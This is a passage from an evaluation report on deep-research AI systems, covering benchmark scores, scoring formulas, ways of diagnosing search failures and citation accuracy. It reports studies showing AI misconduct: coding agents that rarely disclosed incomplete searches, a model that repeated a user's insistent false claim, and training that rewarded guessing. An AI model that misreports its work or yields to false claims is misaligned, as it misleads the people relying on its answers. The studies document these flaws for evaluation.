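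A system's final score is the average of its 144 case scores, which is 49.45 for o3-deep-research. Its average breadth is 45.77 and its average depth 54.32, and the geometric mean of those two averages is slightly higher, at 49.86. Averaging breadth and depth across cases before combining them hides lopsided reports. Suppose a system scores 20 for breadth and 80 for depth in one case, and the reverse in another. Its coverage is 40 in both cases, so its average coverage is 40, but its average breadth and depth are both 50, and so is their geometric mean. The gap for o3-deep-research is only 0.4 points because the ratio of its breadth to its depth was fairly steady from case to case.

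These formulas are complicated, but they match experts' ratings better than a simple count of satisfied items does. Experts rated 72 reports without knowing which system had written them. Within each case, the rank correlation between their ratings and overall coverage averaged 0.83, compared with 0.60 for the simple count.

### Sixteen systems on DRBench Pro

Huang and colleagues tested three groups of systems: services built for deep research, general models using their own company's web search (plus Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro), and general models in a framework the team wrote. The costs are per report and cover model calls.

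| System | Overall | Breadth | Depth | Words | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep research systems* | | | | | |
| o3 Deep Research | 49.45 | 45.77 | 54.32 | 5,298 | 2.13 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 46.06 | 40.00 | 54.08 | 8,987 | 0.56 |
| Qwen Deep Research | 35.16 | 29.33 | 43.37 | 4,076 | 0.21 |
| *Models with their own search* | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.04 | 53.09 | 61.91 | 5,273 | 1.81 |
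| Grok 4.5 | 50.98 | 49.06 | 53.69 | 1,732 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.80 | 43.13 | 53.96 | 4,447 | 1.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.50 | 42.65 | 49.44 | 1,523 | 0.17 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 44.76 | 40.86 | 50.24 | 3,049 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 36.53 | 31.08 | 44.09 | 3,091 | 0.09 |
| *Models in the team's framework* | | | | | |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 47.94 | 46.62 | 50.37 | 2,302 | 0.44 |
| MiniMax M3 | 45.34 | 44.34 | 47.55 | 1,995 | 0.06 |
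| GLM 5.2 | 45.34 | 44.61 | 47.09 | 1,599 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 42.63 | 41.42 | 45.04 | 1,477 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.22 | 36.96 | 43.03 | 1,380 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 36.10 | 35.37 | 37.94 | 859 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.00 | 30.43 | 34.82 | 630 | 0.07 |

General assistants took the top two places, but neither kind of system was consistently better. The team had run three systems on a larger pool of 720 cases to see how much the choice of cases mattered. Across random sets of 144 cases from that pool, their scores typically varied by about 1 point, so gaps of less than 2 or 3 points in the table are uncertain.

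The two OpenAI results compare o3-deep-research, a specialised model, with GPT-5.6 Sol, its official replacement. The older model scored 1.65 points higher, a difference too small to show which is better, and cost about 60% more. On BrowseComp, OpenAI's original deep research model had scored 39 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's models had become much better at finding hidden facts in a year, but the coverage of their reports had apparently improved little, at least on the report test.

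Perplexity's two services also had similar scores. Sonar Deep Research scored 1.3 points more than Sonar Reasoning Pro, but it cost about 11 times as much and its reports were three times as long.

About 80% of the test's items lie three links from the main topic, and a report that covered all 306 would probably be tedious, so a score of 57 doesn't mean that Claude's reports left out 43% of what a reader needed. The test also doesn't penalise padding, or false statements that no item checks.

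Longer reports can satisfy more items. When the team asked the seven models in its framework to aim for 1,200 words on 24 cases, Qwen3.8 Max cut its reports almost in half, and its score fell from 49.1 to 43.3. Gemma 4 wrote more than before and gained 2 points. But length doesn't fully explain the scores, since Grok 4.5 came second with reports a fifth as long as Sonar Deep Research's.

Claude Opus 5 may also lead because an earlier Claude model chose the topics and wrote the questions and rubrics. To check this, the team rebuilt ten cases with Kimi K2.6 and tested four systems on them. Claude still came first, but its lead over Grok 4.5 fell from 5.6 points to 2.6, and its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 10.2 to 6.0. With only ten cases, the 2.6-point lead over Grok could be luck.

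### Three results for Qwen

Qwen3.8 Max scored 36.53 with Alibaba's own web search and 47.94 in the team's framework. That 11-point gain is about as much as a change of harness could add on short answers. Alibaba's research product, Qwen Deep Research, scored 35.16.

But this framework searches a copy of Wikipedia, and the rubrics also came from Wikipedia. When a model opens the article on roguelikes, it reads the sentences that link the subject to all ten branches. Those links count heavily towards breadth, which accounted for most of the gain (15.5 points, compared with 6.3 for depth).

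The framework differs in other ways that could also have raised breadth. It makes the model split each question into three parts, research them separately and then check for gaps. Qwen3.8 Max also cost almost five times as much per report in the framework as with Alibaba's search, which suggests that it did more work.

Huang and colleagues also showed that a system can score well without the Wikipedia copy. They ran DeepSeek V4 Flash on 24 cases in LangChain's Open Deep Research, a free harness that searched the open web. The model scored 57.1, compared with 45.4 in the Wikipedia framework. However, it made about 134 searches per report instead of 10 and wrote five times as many words, so the test doesn't measure how much Wikipedia helps when the effort is equal.

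Searching Wikipedia doesn't find everything a report should cover, either. In another sample of 24 cases, the team scored the pages that Qwen3.8 Max had retrieved as if they were a report. The pages scored 49 for breadth and 55 for depth, both below the averages for Claude Opus 5's finished reports. Across the seven models in the framework, the reports then failed to fully cover 47% of the items that the retrieved pages had fully covered.

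The team did not test its framework on the open web with its usual limits. The Qwen results therefore show that the set-up matters a great deal, but not that Alibaba's search is worse than a simple framework.

### Research products and assistants in 2025

Research products had a clearer lead in older tests. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 100 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, written by experts in 22 fields. To choose a realistic mix of topics, the team studied 96,147 questions that people had asked a chatbot with web search.

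The test gives each report two scores, RACE for the report itself and FACT for its citations. For RACE, Gemini 2.5 Pro compares the report with a reference report on comprehensiveness, depth, readability and how well it follows the instructions. For FACT, Gemini 2.5 Flash checks whether the page cited for each claim supports it. The table gives the results for research products alongside those that Haque and colleagues list for assistants with search.

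| Company | Assistant with search | Report score | Supported citations (%) | Research product | Report score | Supported citations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 35.1 | 88.4 | OpenAI Deep Research | 47.0 | 78.0 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.1 | 81.8 | Gemini Deep Research | 48.9 | 81.4 |
| Perplexity | Sonar Reasoning | 40.2 | 48.7 | Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3 | 90.2 |

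Every research product wrote better reports than the same company's assistant, but only Perplexity's also had more reliable citations than the company's assistant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search scored about 40 for its reports, about the same as xAI's research product.

OpenAI's 12-point gain comes partly from using o3 instead of the older GPT-4o. Google's two systems used the same model, so comparing them should give a better idea of what the research mode added. But the reference reports came from Gemini Deep Research itself and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the scoring may have favoured Google's product.

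The percentage of supported citations also doesn't show how many citations a report contains. Gemini Deep Research averaged 111 supported citations per report, and Perplexity's product averaged 31. Their accuracy rates imply that the average Gemini report also had roughly 25 unsupported citations, and the average Perplexity report roughly 3.

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) argues that scoring only the final report shows too little about how well a system searches and reasons. It adds checklists to the same tasks.

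*LiveResearchBench* (2025), a test with 100 tasks, found smaller gaps for two of the three companies. In the coverage scores reproduced by Huang and colleagues, OpenAI's research product scored 85.0 and GPT-5 with search 83.4, while Google's pair scored 75.8 and 73.1. Perplexity's research product led Sonar Reasoning Pro by much more, 65.5 to 46.7. GPT-5 scored only 61.6 and 65.3 when the testers put it in two outside research frameworks, so an elaborate framework can also make reports worse. Across the test, most systems collected information well but struggled to draw insights from it.

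### Company reports for investors

Haque and colleagues at the bank JPMorganChase compared AI systems with professional analysts. They collected 100 reports by two research firms, A and B, on 25 large American companies, and had the AI systems write reports in each firm's format. GPT-5 graded the reports on a scale from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent).

| Author | Kind | Firm A's format | Firm B's format |
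|---|---|---|---|
| Professional analysts | People | 2.84 | 1.96 |
| Gemini Deep Research | Research product | 2.30 | 1.78 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | Research product | 2.12 | 1.68 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Research product | 2.02 | 1.57 |
| Sonar Pro | Assistant with search | 1.70 | 1.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Assistant with search | 1.59 | 1.25 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | Assistant with search | 1.54 | 1.47 |
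| GPT-4o | Assistant with search | 1.50 | 1.40 |
| GPT-4o mini | Assistant with search | 1.42 | 1.32 |

The research products beat all the assistants in both formats, though only narrowly in Firm B's. But the assistants were weaker models. Google's product, for example, ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while its assistant was the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of these models is current, so the table is weak evidence of how today's assistants would do.

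Gemini Deep Research received the best grades, but its cited sources supported a smaller share of its claims than OpenAI's did. In Firm A's format, the sources supported 70% of the claims checked in Gemini's reports, compared with 86% in OpenAI's.

Systems that wrote better reports didn't reliably give better investment advice. Among buy and sell recommendations in Firm A's format, GPT-4o with search correctly predicted whether the share price would be higher or lower six months later 84% of the time, compared with 67% to 76% for the research products. In Firm B's format, OpenAI's research product did best, at 78%. These percentages call for caution because the team generated the AI reports after the analysts had published theirs, and sometimes after the company had announced its results. The team instructed the systems to use only earlier information, and nearly all the cited sources met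 that requirement, but a system could still have read later news without citing it.

### The same Claude models in Perplexity's product

*DRACO* (2026), a test by Perplexity, includes a closer comparison. The company ran its own research product with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and tested the same two models with Anthropic's search and code tools. Each pair therefore differed only in the harness.

The 100 tasks started as real requests to Perplexity. The company chose ones where users had seemed unhappy with the response, then removed personal details and made the requests more specific. Experts wrote an average of 39 rubric items for each. Unlike DRBench Pro, this test subtracts points for mistakes:

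score = (sum of the weights of all items met) / (sum of the positive weights)

with results below 0% or above 100% cut off at those limits. Items that describe mistakes have negative weights. If the positive weights add up to 200 and a report earns 160 of them, it scores 80%. One mistake with a weight of −50 would bring it down to 55%, and dangerous medical advice, which can have a weight of −500, would bring it to zero.

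Perplexity used Gemini 3 Pro as its main judge and repeated the scoring with two others.

| System | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 in Perplexity's product | 70.5 | 75.5 | 50.4 |
| Opus 4.5 in Perplexity's product | 67.2 | 70.3 | 43.3 |
| Opus 4.6 with Anthropic's tools | 59.8 | 70.1 | 42.7 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 59.0 | 61.4 | 37.8 |
| o3 Deep Research | 52.1 | 49.4 | 31.7 |
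| Opus 4.5 with Anthropic's tools | 46.7 | 58.7 | 31.9 |
| o4-mini Deep Research | 41.9 | 41.7 | 25.3 |

In the main judge's scores, Perplexity's harness added 20.5 points to Opus 4.5 but only 10.7 to the newer Opus 4.6. The other judges' scores also showed a smaller gain for the newer model. This may be because Opus 4.6 did more of the planning and checking itself, leaving less for the harness to add.

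Opus 4.6 with ordinary search also outscored Google's and OpenAI's research products, whichever model was the judge. The order of at least one pair of systems changed with the judge, although the company describes the ranking as stable. Gemini 3 Pro scored o3 Deep Research 5 points above Opus 4.5 with search, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored it 9 points below. A judge may give higher scores to reports from its own family of models.

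Perplexity's harness helped more with some subjects than others. It beat Claude with ordinary search by 22.5 points in finance and 1.6 in law when both used Opus 4.6. On tasks that involved finding obscure information, Claude was 8 points ahead, which fits FutureSearch's finding that a research mode doesn't always help with questions that have checkable answers. Each subject made up only a small share of the 100 tasks, so these differences are rough.

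Perplexity had an interest in the result and wrote the instructions that Claude received. But it also made choices that worked against its own product. It picked requests that its service had apparently handled badly, and it sent a task back for revision if its product scored above 90%. An outside group should repeat the comparison, but a lead of 5 to 11 points under three judges is reasonable evidence that the harness improved Opus 4.6's reports.

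### General models with the same tools

LifeSearch tests 12 general models in the same harness, which includes a search engine, a page reader and the ability to run code, so the models do not differ in their search tools. It includes no research products. Wang and colleagues ran every task three times, using each model's highest reasoning setting if it had one. The last column repeats the BrowseComp scores that the models' developers reported using their own set-ups.

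| Model | LifeSearch score (%) | Rounds per task | Report length (characters) | BrowseComp (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.4 | 86 | 23,679 | 90.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.1 | 39 | 12,264 | 90.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 45.8 | 19 | 7,832 | 91.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41.9 | 12 | 7,576 | 84.3 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 scored almost the same on BrowseComp, but their report scores differed by up to 18 points. Someone who needs reports therefore can't use BrowseComp scores to choose among them.

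GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 5 by 7 points on LifeSearch but trailed it by 9 on DRBench Pro. The models used their own companies' search tools in DRBench Pro and shared tools in LifeSearch. About 40% of LifeSearch's rubric items refer to a specific figure, event or document, while DRBench Pro's are about connections between topics. Nobody has tested which of these differences caused the reversal.

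Across the 12 models, those that worked for more rounds generally scored higher (rank correlation 0.76). Length alone did not guarantee quality, as ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro wrote about as much as Claude Opus 5 but scored 13 points lower.

Some failures had little to do with finding information. GPT-5.6 Sol and Doubao sometimes stopped to ask the user a question, and because nobody was there to reply, the run ended without a report. Other models ignored the dates in the request. One task asked for a profile of a software project as of July 20, 2026, and DeepSeek V4 Pro used figures from August 21. The report disclosed this, but the judge still failed it on the item that required all information to predate the cut-off.

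## Finding where a multi-round search went wrong

A test score doesn't show whether a model missed the right page, found it and ignored it, or ran out of rounds before answering, but the trajectory usually does. These failures need different fixes. A better search engine can bring up a missing page, but it can't make the model use a page it has already found.

### Five questions to ask of a trajectory

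To read a trajectory, a person needs the right answer and at least one page that supports it. BrowseComp-Plus supplies both, but for an organisation's own questions, someone has to find them first. The reader then goes through the trajectory in order and stops at the first check where the answer is "no".

| Question | Where to look | Likely problem if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Did a search return the right page? | Queries and lists of results | Poor queries or a weak search engine |
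| Did the model open it? | Requests to open pages | Uninformative titles or previews |
| Did the model notice the passage? | Text it received, and its next piece of reasoning | The harness cut the passage off, or the model overlooked it |
| Did it revise its belief? | The answer it favoured before and after | Attachment to an earlier guess |
| Did it give an answer? | The last message and the reason the run ended | A limit on rounds or text, or a format the scorer can't read |

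Suppose a run on the Fields Medal question ends with "Harvard". If McMullen's CV never appeared in the results, the queries need improving. If the model opened the CV but the harness passed on only the first half of the page, the model may not have received the line about Williams College. If the model quoted that line and still answered "Harvard", more searching wouldn't have helped.

The first "no" only suggests where the search failed. A model can learn a fact from a preview or another page, so an unopened page may not have mattered. A tester can check this by running the question again with the suspected step done for the model, either by putting the right page at the top of the results or by pasting the passage into the prompt. If the model then answers correctly in most of several attempts, the diagnosis is probably right.

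Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, sorted the errors of six open models on BrowseComp-Plus into retrieval failures, where the model never retrieved a document containing the answer, and failures to use the evidence, where it had retrieved one. All six models used the same harness and search engine. Retrieval failures made up 52% to 64% of the errors for five models and 48% for Kimi K2.6. On the 366 questions where some models retrieved a document containing the answer and others didn't, the models that retrieved one were right 74% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

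A retrieval failure can start with a mistake in reasoning. One question asked for a state's bird and gave clues such as the height of the capitol and the state's population growth. GLM 5.1 took a clue about a neighbouring country to mean the state could be outside the United States. It settled on Uttarakhand in India, explained away the clues that didn't fit, and answered "Himalayan monal". Kimi K2.6 went through American states one at a time, checked each against the clues, and reached Idaho and the mountain bluebird. The two models made almost the same number of searches, 38 and 37. A better search engine would hardly have helped GLM 5.1, so anyone reading a trajectory should also ask why the model sent those queries.

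Scoring software can also mark correct answers as wrong. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) describes a side test in which a small model was scored as getting 154 of 400 questions right normally and none of 400 after a misleading hint. All 800 answers were correct, but the prompt had asked for a source marker, and the software rejected every answer with one attached.

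Automatic checks for this problem also need care. Liu and colleagues attributed about a fifth of Kimi K2.6's wrong answers to formatting or trivial differences because the text closely resembled the official answer, but their measure would also treat "1987" as a badly formatted "1988".

### How small errors add up

A report that depends on ten facts can be unreliable even if the system rarely gets any one of them wrong. If it finds each fact correctly with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* facts are correct is

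*P* = *p*ⁿ

With ten facts and a 95% chance for each, this is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Now suppose the system checks every fact and repairs a share *r* of its errors. The chance becomes

*P* = [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]ⁿ

If checking fixes four out of five errors, the error rate per fact falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance that all ten facts in the report are correct rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

| Facts needed | All correct without checking | All correct if checking repairs 4 in 5 errors |
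|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |

These figures assume that one mistake makes another neither more nor less likely. In practice, errors often occur together because one bad source or misread clue can spoil several facts. The chance of a perfect report is then higher than the formula gives, but imperfect reports contain more errors on average. For example, with 95% accuracy per fact, 95% of ten-fact reports would be perfect if every report were either entirely right or entirely wrong, but only 50% would be perfect if no report had more than one error.

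The steps in a chain of facts, such as a medallist, the medallist's adviser and the adviser's college, don't have to be independent for the multiplication to be exact. Each step only needs a 95% chance of being right when all the earlier steps were right.

The assumption about checking is more doubtful. A model that misread a page may misread it again, and a second page may have copied its error from the first. Checking can also introduce new errors. If a check repairs four errors in five, the chance of a perfect ten-fact report is 90% when it spoils no correct facts, but 82% when it spoils 1% of them.

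### Whether models correct their own mistakes

The main experiment by Pagadala and colleagues, published in November 2026, gives some idea of a realistic repair rate. Four open models first answered BrowseComp-Plus questions from memory. When a model was wrong, the team put its wrong answer back into the conversation and asked again, this time with passages from the test's documents. The team presented the wrong answer as the model's hesitant guess, as the model's confident answer, or as the claim of a user who was "certain" and asked for confirmation. They also varied whether the passages contained the right answer. The experiment covered 709 questions and 26,665 conditions, each a combination of model, question, passages and wording.

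The table shows results for passages that did contain the right answer. Both changes are relative to results with the same passages but no earlier answer in the conversation.

| Model | Correct after its own confident wrong answer (%) | Change due to the confident answer (points) | Change when the user insisted (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.4 | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 93.7 | 0.0 | −3.5 |
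| gpt-oss-120b | 92.9 | −2.0 | −12.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 57.2 | −16.1 | −32.9 |

Since every earlier answer was wrong, the first column shows how often each model corrected the error. Three of the models did so more than four times in five, but Nemotron, a small model from NVIDIA, did so less than three times in five. Nemotron scored about 17 points lower with an insistent user than with its own confident answer. It mostly repeated the user's claim, while gpt-oss-120b more often declined to answer. The insistent version changed the speaker, the wording and the request together, so the experiment can't show which change lowered the scores.

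Repair rates were much lower when the models had to find the evidence themselves. In separate runs on 100 questions, Qwen3.5 answered 26% correctly after a hesitant wrong guess, and Nemotron 19%. Checking that repaired 26% of errors would raise the chance of a perfect ten-fact report from 60% to 69%. BrowseComp-Plus questions are unusually hard to answer by searching, so checking an ordinary date or name should succeed more often.

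The team then helped the two models at different steps, on about 25 questions each. Putting a page with the answer at the top of the first results wasn't enough, because the models opened a page with the decisive evidence in only 36% to 46% of runs. Putting the decisive passage directly into the context worked far better, raising accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron compared with a passage on the same topic that didn't settle the question.

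Nemotron gained less because it often failed to finish. In 19 of 51 runs, it had the decisive passage from the start but kept searching until it reached the 20-round limit, then returned nothing, even when the harness removed the search tool and asked for a final answer. It got 41% of the 51 runs right, compared with 89% when it had the same passages and no search tool.

Returning more results per search also did little to improve accuracy. When the team raised the number from 5 to 20, the share of answer-containing pages that the models retrieved rose by 8.6 points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, well within the range of chance. Measuring retrieval alone would have shown an improvement that users wouldn't have noticed.

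### Lists with items missing

An incomplete list is harder to spot than a wrong answer, because nothing shows what is missing. Suppose 50 documents fit a request, and a system returns 48, of which 31 fit. Its precision is 65% (31/48), its recall is 62% (31/50), and its F1 is 63%. The user may well catch the 17 wrong documents, but has no sign of the 19 that the system missed.

Those are close to the average precision and recall of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in a test from *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026). The test has ten tasks that ask for every matching document in a collection, such as all the medical papers that report a particular drug reaction. The collections hold between about 4,700 and 291,000 documents, of which about 5% typically match. The OpenAI models ran in Codex and Claude Opus 5.5 ran in Claude Code, both harnesses made mainly for programming. For comparison, the team had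 a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, read every document.

| System | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 60.9 | 81.9 | 317 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 65.0 | 69.6 | 173 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex | 64.9 | 62.8 | 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna, reading everything | 43.5 | 80.8 | 29 |

Opus 5.5 had the highest F1 of the three leading models, at 64.4%. It usually divided the documents among dozens of smaller Claude models, which read them in parallel. The two OpenAI models looked at a sample, wrote rules to pick out likely matches and applied them to the rest. In one task, GPT-6.1 Sol had to find statements that contradicted the passage beside them, and almost 99% of the documents never appeared in its context. Its rules relied on cues such as negation, dates and numbers, and missed most of the contradictions. On the full collections, the two OpenAI models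 found only 48% and 53% of the matching documents, compared with 80% and 84% when they searched a tenth of each collection.

In 184 of 200 runs, the Codex agents didn't acknowledge in their final message that the search had been incomplete. Opus 5.5 warned in 72 of 100 runs that its results might be incomplete, and mentioned some narrower limitation in 27 others. Both the model and the harness changed, so the test can't show which was responsible for the difference. Either way, a list without a warning may still be missing a third of its items.

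*MExAS* concludes that searching is the hard part, because all three models scored 93% to 94% F1 when they had only 100 documents to judge. Comparing those scores with the full-task scores exaggerates the difference, because half of the 100 documents matched, compared with about 5% in the full task. A model that accepts 93% of matching documents and 7% of the others has 93% precision when half of the documents match, but only 41% when 5% do. Recall doesn't depend on the share that match in this way, so the OpenAI models' falling recall is better evidence that they searched badly.

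LiveDRBench, the test that Java and colleagues built around their definition of deep research, showed similar gaps on the web in 2025. Its 100 tasks include listing every film that meets several conditions and identifying a material from its measured properties. A correct answer scores zero if all the evidence offered for it is wrong, for example if a system names the right material but cites only a paper that doesn't exist. OpenAI's research product did best, with an F1 of 0.55.

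Java and colleagues also worked out the smallest set of queries each task required and checked what share of them each system covered. OpenAI's product covered 66%, Perplexity's 52% and Google's 47%. DeepResearcher, an open search-specialised model, covered 53%. Systems that explored more separate lines of enquiry tended to have higher F1 scores. But a large number of searches doesn't guarantee that a system covers the necessary queries. DeepResearcher covered more of them than Google's product, although it pursued about 5 independent queries per task, compared with 24 for Google's.

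### Whether more rounds help

Models that search more are not generally more accurate. The table gives Liu and colleagues' results on BrowseComp-Plus with a limit of 128 rounds.

| Model | Correct (%) | Median searches | Runs without an answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1 | 14 | 9.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2 | 22 | 16.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6 | 21 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2 | 19 | 1.3 |
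| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2 | 30 | 38.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0 | 33 | 12.8 |

For every model, failed runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones. A model stops once it has found the answer and otherwise keeps going, so this difference doesn't show that searching causes mistakes. Between 78% and 94% of searches found no new relevant document, and the useful ones came mostly near the start, so most of the extra searching achieved little.

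The team estimates that a limit of 20 searches would have kept 86% to 92% of each model's correct answers, and that a limit of 40 would have kept at least 97%. These estimates are upper bounds because they assume that a model forced to stop early would have given the same answer.

Experiments that change the limit are better evidence. On *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean browsing test, raising the limit from 10 searches to 20 lowered one model's accuracy by 1% and raised another's by 4%. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) compares four ways of training search models and reports that raising the limit above the one used in training improved none of them by more than 0.3 points. Harder questions can benefit from many more calls. For *PrimeSeeker* (2026), a project that trains search models, most curves of solved questions against tool calls levelled off at around 60 to 80 calls.

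Extra computing helps more when it is used for separate searches than when it extends a single one. In *Argus* (2026), several searchers work in parallel and another model pools their evidence. Its accuracy on BrowseComp kept rising as the searchers used up to about 100 times as many tokens, with each doubling adding roughly the same number of points. The system needed 64 times its basic computing to overtake Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another option is to branch a search only when several explanations seem plausible. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) reports consistent gains from this, with fewer tool calls than running complete searches independently. Branching would have suited the question about the state bird, where a second interpretation would have helped GLM 5.1 more than further searches based on the first.

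### Stopping too early and too late

A limit on rounds doesn't distinguish a finished search from a stalled one. In *HALT*, Roh and Han (2026) used software that lists the facts a question requires, checks after each round which of them the retrieved text supports, and stops the search when it supports them all. They tested this on two small Qwen models with a limit of eight rounds. The 3-billion-parameter model searched to the limit on 78% to 88% of questions, depending on the test. The 7-billion-parameter model stopped too early on 51% to 79% of questions, before the software had found support for every fact.

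On one test, the researchers made the larger model keep searching until the evidence was complete on questions where it had stopped too early. Its share of exactly correct answers on those questions doubled from 16% to 32%. Continuing to the eight-round limit every time took more searches and gave 31%.

Much stronger models also stop early. *CAVEAT* (2026) describes a shopping task in which the best product was buried in 88 pages of results. In all 50 of its failed attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol bought an acceptable product from the first page. This is sensible for someone who wants any suitable kettle, but it is a serious fault in a search for the cheapest supplier, especially if the seller controls the order of the results.

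A model can also fail in the opposite way, by continuing to search even after judging its results useless. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a search tool that the researchers could set to return unrelated paragraphs. The models called these results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven models stopped and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered one of them. When the harness forced it to answer, it got 114 right.

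Describing a stopping rule in the prompt had only a partial effect. When the harness enforced the rule, every model succeeded more often with the broken tool. But the forced answers came largely from memory, with no page to support them. A user who needs sources would be better served by a message saying that the search had failed.

### Whether search-specialised models fail differently

Tongyi DeepResearch, the only search-specialised model in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, left 38% of questions unanswered, compared with 1.3% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a general model of similar size. In most of the unanswered runs, Tongyi DeepResearch had filled its context, largely with search results. The harness also contributed to the problem by rejecting about one in nine of the model's search requests because they were in the wrong format.

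On 200 BrowseComp questions with live web search, Tongyi's model instead beat Qwen3.5 by 42.5% to 30.5%. The high share of unanswered questions therefore looks more like a poor match between model and harness than a general weakness of search-specialised models.

*DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) compares how several trained search models and OpenAI's small GPT-5 models behave when a search finds nothing useful. To control what the systems read, the study replaced the search engine with a model that wrote a document for each query. When every document was irrelevant, Search-R1 gave a wrong answer 79% of the time, up from about 20% with good documents. The GPT-5 models more often declined to answer or searched until they reached the limit of 100 calls.

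Search-R1's training is a plausible explanation. It rewarded only correct answers, so guessing could earn a reward and admitting ignorance never could. Rousseau and colleagues also blame such narrow rewards. But Search-R1 is a small model built on an old base, and the team didn't test that base model without search training. Search training also doesn't always produce a model that guesses, since SpiqaDR, another small search-trained model, declined to answer 38% of the time under the same conditions.

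*SAAS* (2026) gives more direct evidence by following a single model as it learns to search with a reward only for the final answer. The share of redundant search steps rose throughout training and approached 50%, as one would expect from a method that reinforces every query in a successful attempt, including the redundant ones. General models also make redundant searches. Liu and colleagues tested six models, five of them general, and reported that after a model had first retrieved a document containing the answer, 58% to 74% of its later searches found nothing new.

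## Checking whether the cited sources support the answer

Commercial products rarely show users a full trajectory, but nearly all show links that anyone can check. An answer with a link after every sentence can still be badly sourced, because a link may not work or may lead to a page that doesn't support the answer.

### Four tests

A well-sourced answer passes four tests:

- The link works.
- The page says what the answer says it does (citation support).
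- The page is the original source, such as a person's own CV, and not a copy or summary.
- Every claim that needs a citation has one.

An answer can pass one check and fail another. Suppose a system correctly states that McMullen earned his first degree at Williams College. The table shows how five versions of this answer would do on each check.

| What the answer cites | Link works? | Page supports the claim? | Original source? |
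|---|---|---|---|
| McMullen's CV | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An encyclopaedia article that names Williams | Yes | Yes | No |
| A Harvard profile that mentions only his doctorate | Yes | No | No |
| An old address for the CV, now dead | No | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| Nothing | No citation | No citation | No citation |

Someone who only clicked the links would accept the first three versions, although the third gives no evidence for the claim. None of these tests would catch a page that supports the claim but is itself false.

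### Citation precision and recall

Two measures summarise how well a whole answer is sourced:

citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

citation recall = claims that their citations fully support / claims that need a citation

Here is an answer with five claims, all true:

| Claim | Cited page | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| McMullen won the Fields Medal in 1998 | Official list of medallists | Yes |
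| He advised Maryam Mirzakhani | An obituary and a university news story | Yes, both |
| He took his first degree at Williams College | Harvard profile | No |
| He took his doctorate at Harvard | His CV | Yes |
| Mirzakhani grew up in Tehran | None | No citation |

Four of the five citations support their claims, so precision is 80%. Three of the five claims have full support, so recall is 60%. If the system deleted the Harvard profile citation, precision would rise to 100% but recall would stay at 60%. A system that cites rarely can therefore have high precision while leaving most of its claims without evidence.

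In an early study that used both measures, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had 34 people check AI search engines. According to Future AGI, a software vendor, 74.5% of citations supported their sentence (precision), but only 51.5% of sentences had full support (recall). Perplexity had higher recall than Bing Chat (68.7% against 58.7%) but lower precision (72.7% against 89.5%).

### Links that lead nowhere

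In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tried to open the links in answers that ten systems had written for DeepResearch Bench in 2025. They looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. An archived copy showed that the page had once existed, and they classed dead links with no copy as invented.

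| System | Links tested | Dead (%) | Invented (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5 | 13.3 |

The researchers conclude that research products invent more links than assistants with search, 10.7% against 4.8%. But they tested only two research products, and Google's supplied 73% of the links from the two, so the 10.7% average mostly reflects Gemini's links. OpenAI's research product invented a smaller share of its links than GPT-4o did, and had about the same total share of dead links.

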